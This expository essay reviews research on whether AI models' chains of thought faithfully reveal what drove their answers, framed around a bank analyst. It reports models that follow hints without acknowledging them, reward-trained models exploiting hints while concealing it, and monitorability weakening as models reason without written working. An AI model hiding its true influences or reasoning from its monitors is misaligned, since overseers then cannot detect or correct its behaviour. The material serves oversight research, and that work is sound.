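Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they attributed an answer to an authority or arranged the worked examples so that the correct options followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the cause.

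In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, the model used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The rates ran from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

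| Content of the hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged in the reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4 |

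The two hints that the models acknowledged least are also the most likely to appear in a bank's files, where a model may well read a colleague's opinion or its own earlier verdict.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The rates in the table come from an AI judge that checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, rather than merely mentioning it. A second method, which searched for keywords first, found acknowledgements of the professor in 97.3% of cases, compared with 53.9% under the judge's method. The models apparently mentioned the professor almost every time, but often gave something else as the basis for their answer.

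Some of the answers may also have changed by chance. If a model is about equally likely to give either of two answers, any added text can change which one it gives. The hint's content then had no influence that the model's reasoning should have mentioned. This would matter most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which changed the fewest answers. *CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter test. It uses open-ended questions, so that a model is unlikely to produce the hinted answer by chance, and counts only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint.

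### What the visible answer leaves out

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) uses the same data to compare the chain of thought with the answer a user would see. The table covers the 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Chain of thought doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

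An analyst who saw only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in two thirds of these cases, compared with about one in eight for an operator who also read the chain of thought. The gap varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its answers, but its chain of thought did so 93% of the time.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much the models concealed in their answers. Young asked the models only to select one option, so a short answer could omit the hint because it contained no reasons. Young also counted keywords, including ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by coincidence in thousands of words of reasoning than in a brief answer. A test closer to the analyst's case would be to ask each model to explain its recommendation and then check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

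### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that omitting a hint does not by itself make reasoning unfaithful. A network performs a vast number of operations at once, so any account of its computation in sentences has to leave things out. An incomplete account may still describe part of what drove the answer.

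They repeated the hint test on three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the answers it changed. They then replaced the chain of thought in those failures with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. Where the answer changed, the model had been using the reasoning it wrote, even though that reasoning omitted the hint.

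This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help the analyst much. A model that has read the colleague's note might write a one-sided case for fraud and then base its verdict on that case. Removing the written case would change the verdict, so the text would pass the test with the dots, but the analyst would still not learn that the note had biased the argument.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times and calculated the probability that at least one of k attempts would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this probability reached almost 90% for one model at 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in tags or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava take the 90% result as a sign that single explanations are often just incomplete. However, a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt would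 give about the same figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and an operator normally has only one chain of thought to read.

Even when the reasoning does affect the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step with the quantities that reinforcement learning uses for actions:

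A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here, s is everything written so far and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model ends with the same final answer if it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is that probability after it writes step a. Du and colleagues estimated both by restarting the model 50 times from each point.

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice remarked that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect on its final answer. The second, though worded much like the first, led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the probability of that answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read such solutions identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what was achievable. Training a judge for the task helped considerably with solutions that reached a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones. The experiment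 used small models and mathematics problems, and did not test human judges. Still, it gives operators reason to doubt that the most striking sentence in an agent's reasoning determined what the agent did.

### Harder problems without written working

Du and colleagues cite earlier research that found written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Similarly, a person who can't multiply two large numbers in their head has to write down the working, where anyone can inspect it. This assurance of faithfulness weakens as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

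AISI measured how well models solve mathematics problems without written working, rating each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems of about 40 minutes' difficulty, while no model AISI had tested before had got beyond about 6 minutes. These results don't show how often the model leaves important reasoning out of what it writes in ordinary use.

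AISI is interested in monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability is a weaker standard than faithfulness, because a reviewer can still spot a problem from reasoning that omits much of what drove a decision. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

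A month earlier, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had examined the causes. Wang, Low and colleagues tracked two indirect indicators of monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Reasoning without a chain of thought improved with some changes to the network's design and with lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction after initial training. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. The team calls both indicators imperfect, but expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

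The finding about perplexity is awkward for developers, because better prediction is a main goal of that initial training. draganover (2026) gathered further evidence of the same link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. The effect of later training is less clear. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that models had little control over their chains of thought, and that more of this later training reduced that control. The two results can both be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards.

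A more direct measurement supports the same conclusion as the indicators. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chain of thought contained less information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' chains of thought did about theirs.

### How people use the explanations

A language model's well-written explanation can also convince readers even when its reasoning is unsound. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of thought, some of which contained errors that the researchers had inserted. People who agreed with the model and trusted it more were less likely to detect the errors. The researchers conclude that trust mainly reflected agreement with the model's verdict, not the quality of its reasoning.

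This correlation could arise because agreement makes people read less carefully, or because people who miss an error may have no reason to disagree. Either way, the analyst will have trouble catching a mistake in a conclusion she already finds plausible. Missing steps were especially hard to spot, perhaps because readers fill them in without noticing, as they do in everyday arguments. The hint tests suggest that omissions are also common in the models' own reasoning.

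Sources let people check an answer against something outside the model, which is what Fok and Weld want from an explanation. In the experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. Most explanations did worse in the experiments on recommendations, where people often accepted more advice whether it was right or wrong. The researchers add that irrelevant sources or broken links would presumably not help.

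Sources can also do harm. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment, physicians mostly resisted a wrong answer when no source seemed to support it, but mostly accepted it when one did. A citation therefore seems to help most when readers can see that the source doesn't support a wrong answer. If a hurried analyst sees that a source exists but doesn't open it, the citation may only make the answer look better supported.

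An explanation's length is a poor guide to its quality. In Anthropic's experiments, chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, and Young found no consistent relation between length and faithfulness across 12 models. More text can still make people feel better informed, as it did when Truss and colleagues added paragraphs to charts. But the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment did best with step-by-step explanations, so short explanations are not always safer.

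*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes comparing formats of written reasoning by whether people can follow how the steps depend on one another, whether they can find the step where an error began, and whether their trust matches the available evidence. Finding where an error began is the closest of the three to an analyst's work.

### Written reasoning as evidence

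An operator can learn a lot from a chain of thought even if it may be incomplete. For example, an agent's log might show that it deleted a folder, while its reasoning shows that it took the folder for a temporary copy. The operator can then check whether the folder was a temporary copy. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring chains of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends such monitoring on similar grounds, as an imperfect method to use alongside others, and warns that developers could lose the ability to do it through their training choices.

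A model's reasoning is better evidence of what influenced its decision than of what didn't. Suppose a model has flagged 100 payments, all with the colleague's note on file, and the note decided 30 of them. If the model acknowledges the note in 40% of those 30 cases and never mentions it in the other 70, 12 chains of thought mention it and 88 don't. The analyst can be sure that the note decided those 12. But it also decided 18 of the 88, so when the note isn't mentioned, her estimate that it decided the case falls only from 30% to 20%. With an acknowledgement rate of 90%, it would fall to 4% (3 out of 73). Acknowledgement rates among Young's 12 models range from about 40% to about 90%, so the strength of an omission as evidence depends heavily on the model.

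Developers may be able to raise that rate. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This made the reasoning more useful to monitors in three models whose chains of thought had deteriorated, and it also helped with models whose reasoning had not been degraded. However, the reward doesn't directly require a model to disclose every influence. Reasoning that argues for fraud predicts the verdict "fraud" very well, whether or not it mentions the colleague's note.

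Researchers can also measure the network's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which such measurements, taken before the model wrote any reasoning, predicted its use of hints as accurately as an AI monitor that read the whole chain of thought. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to these measurements, but it can still repeat the hint test on its own files by deleting the colleague's note, running the model again several times and checking whether the verdict changes.
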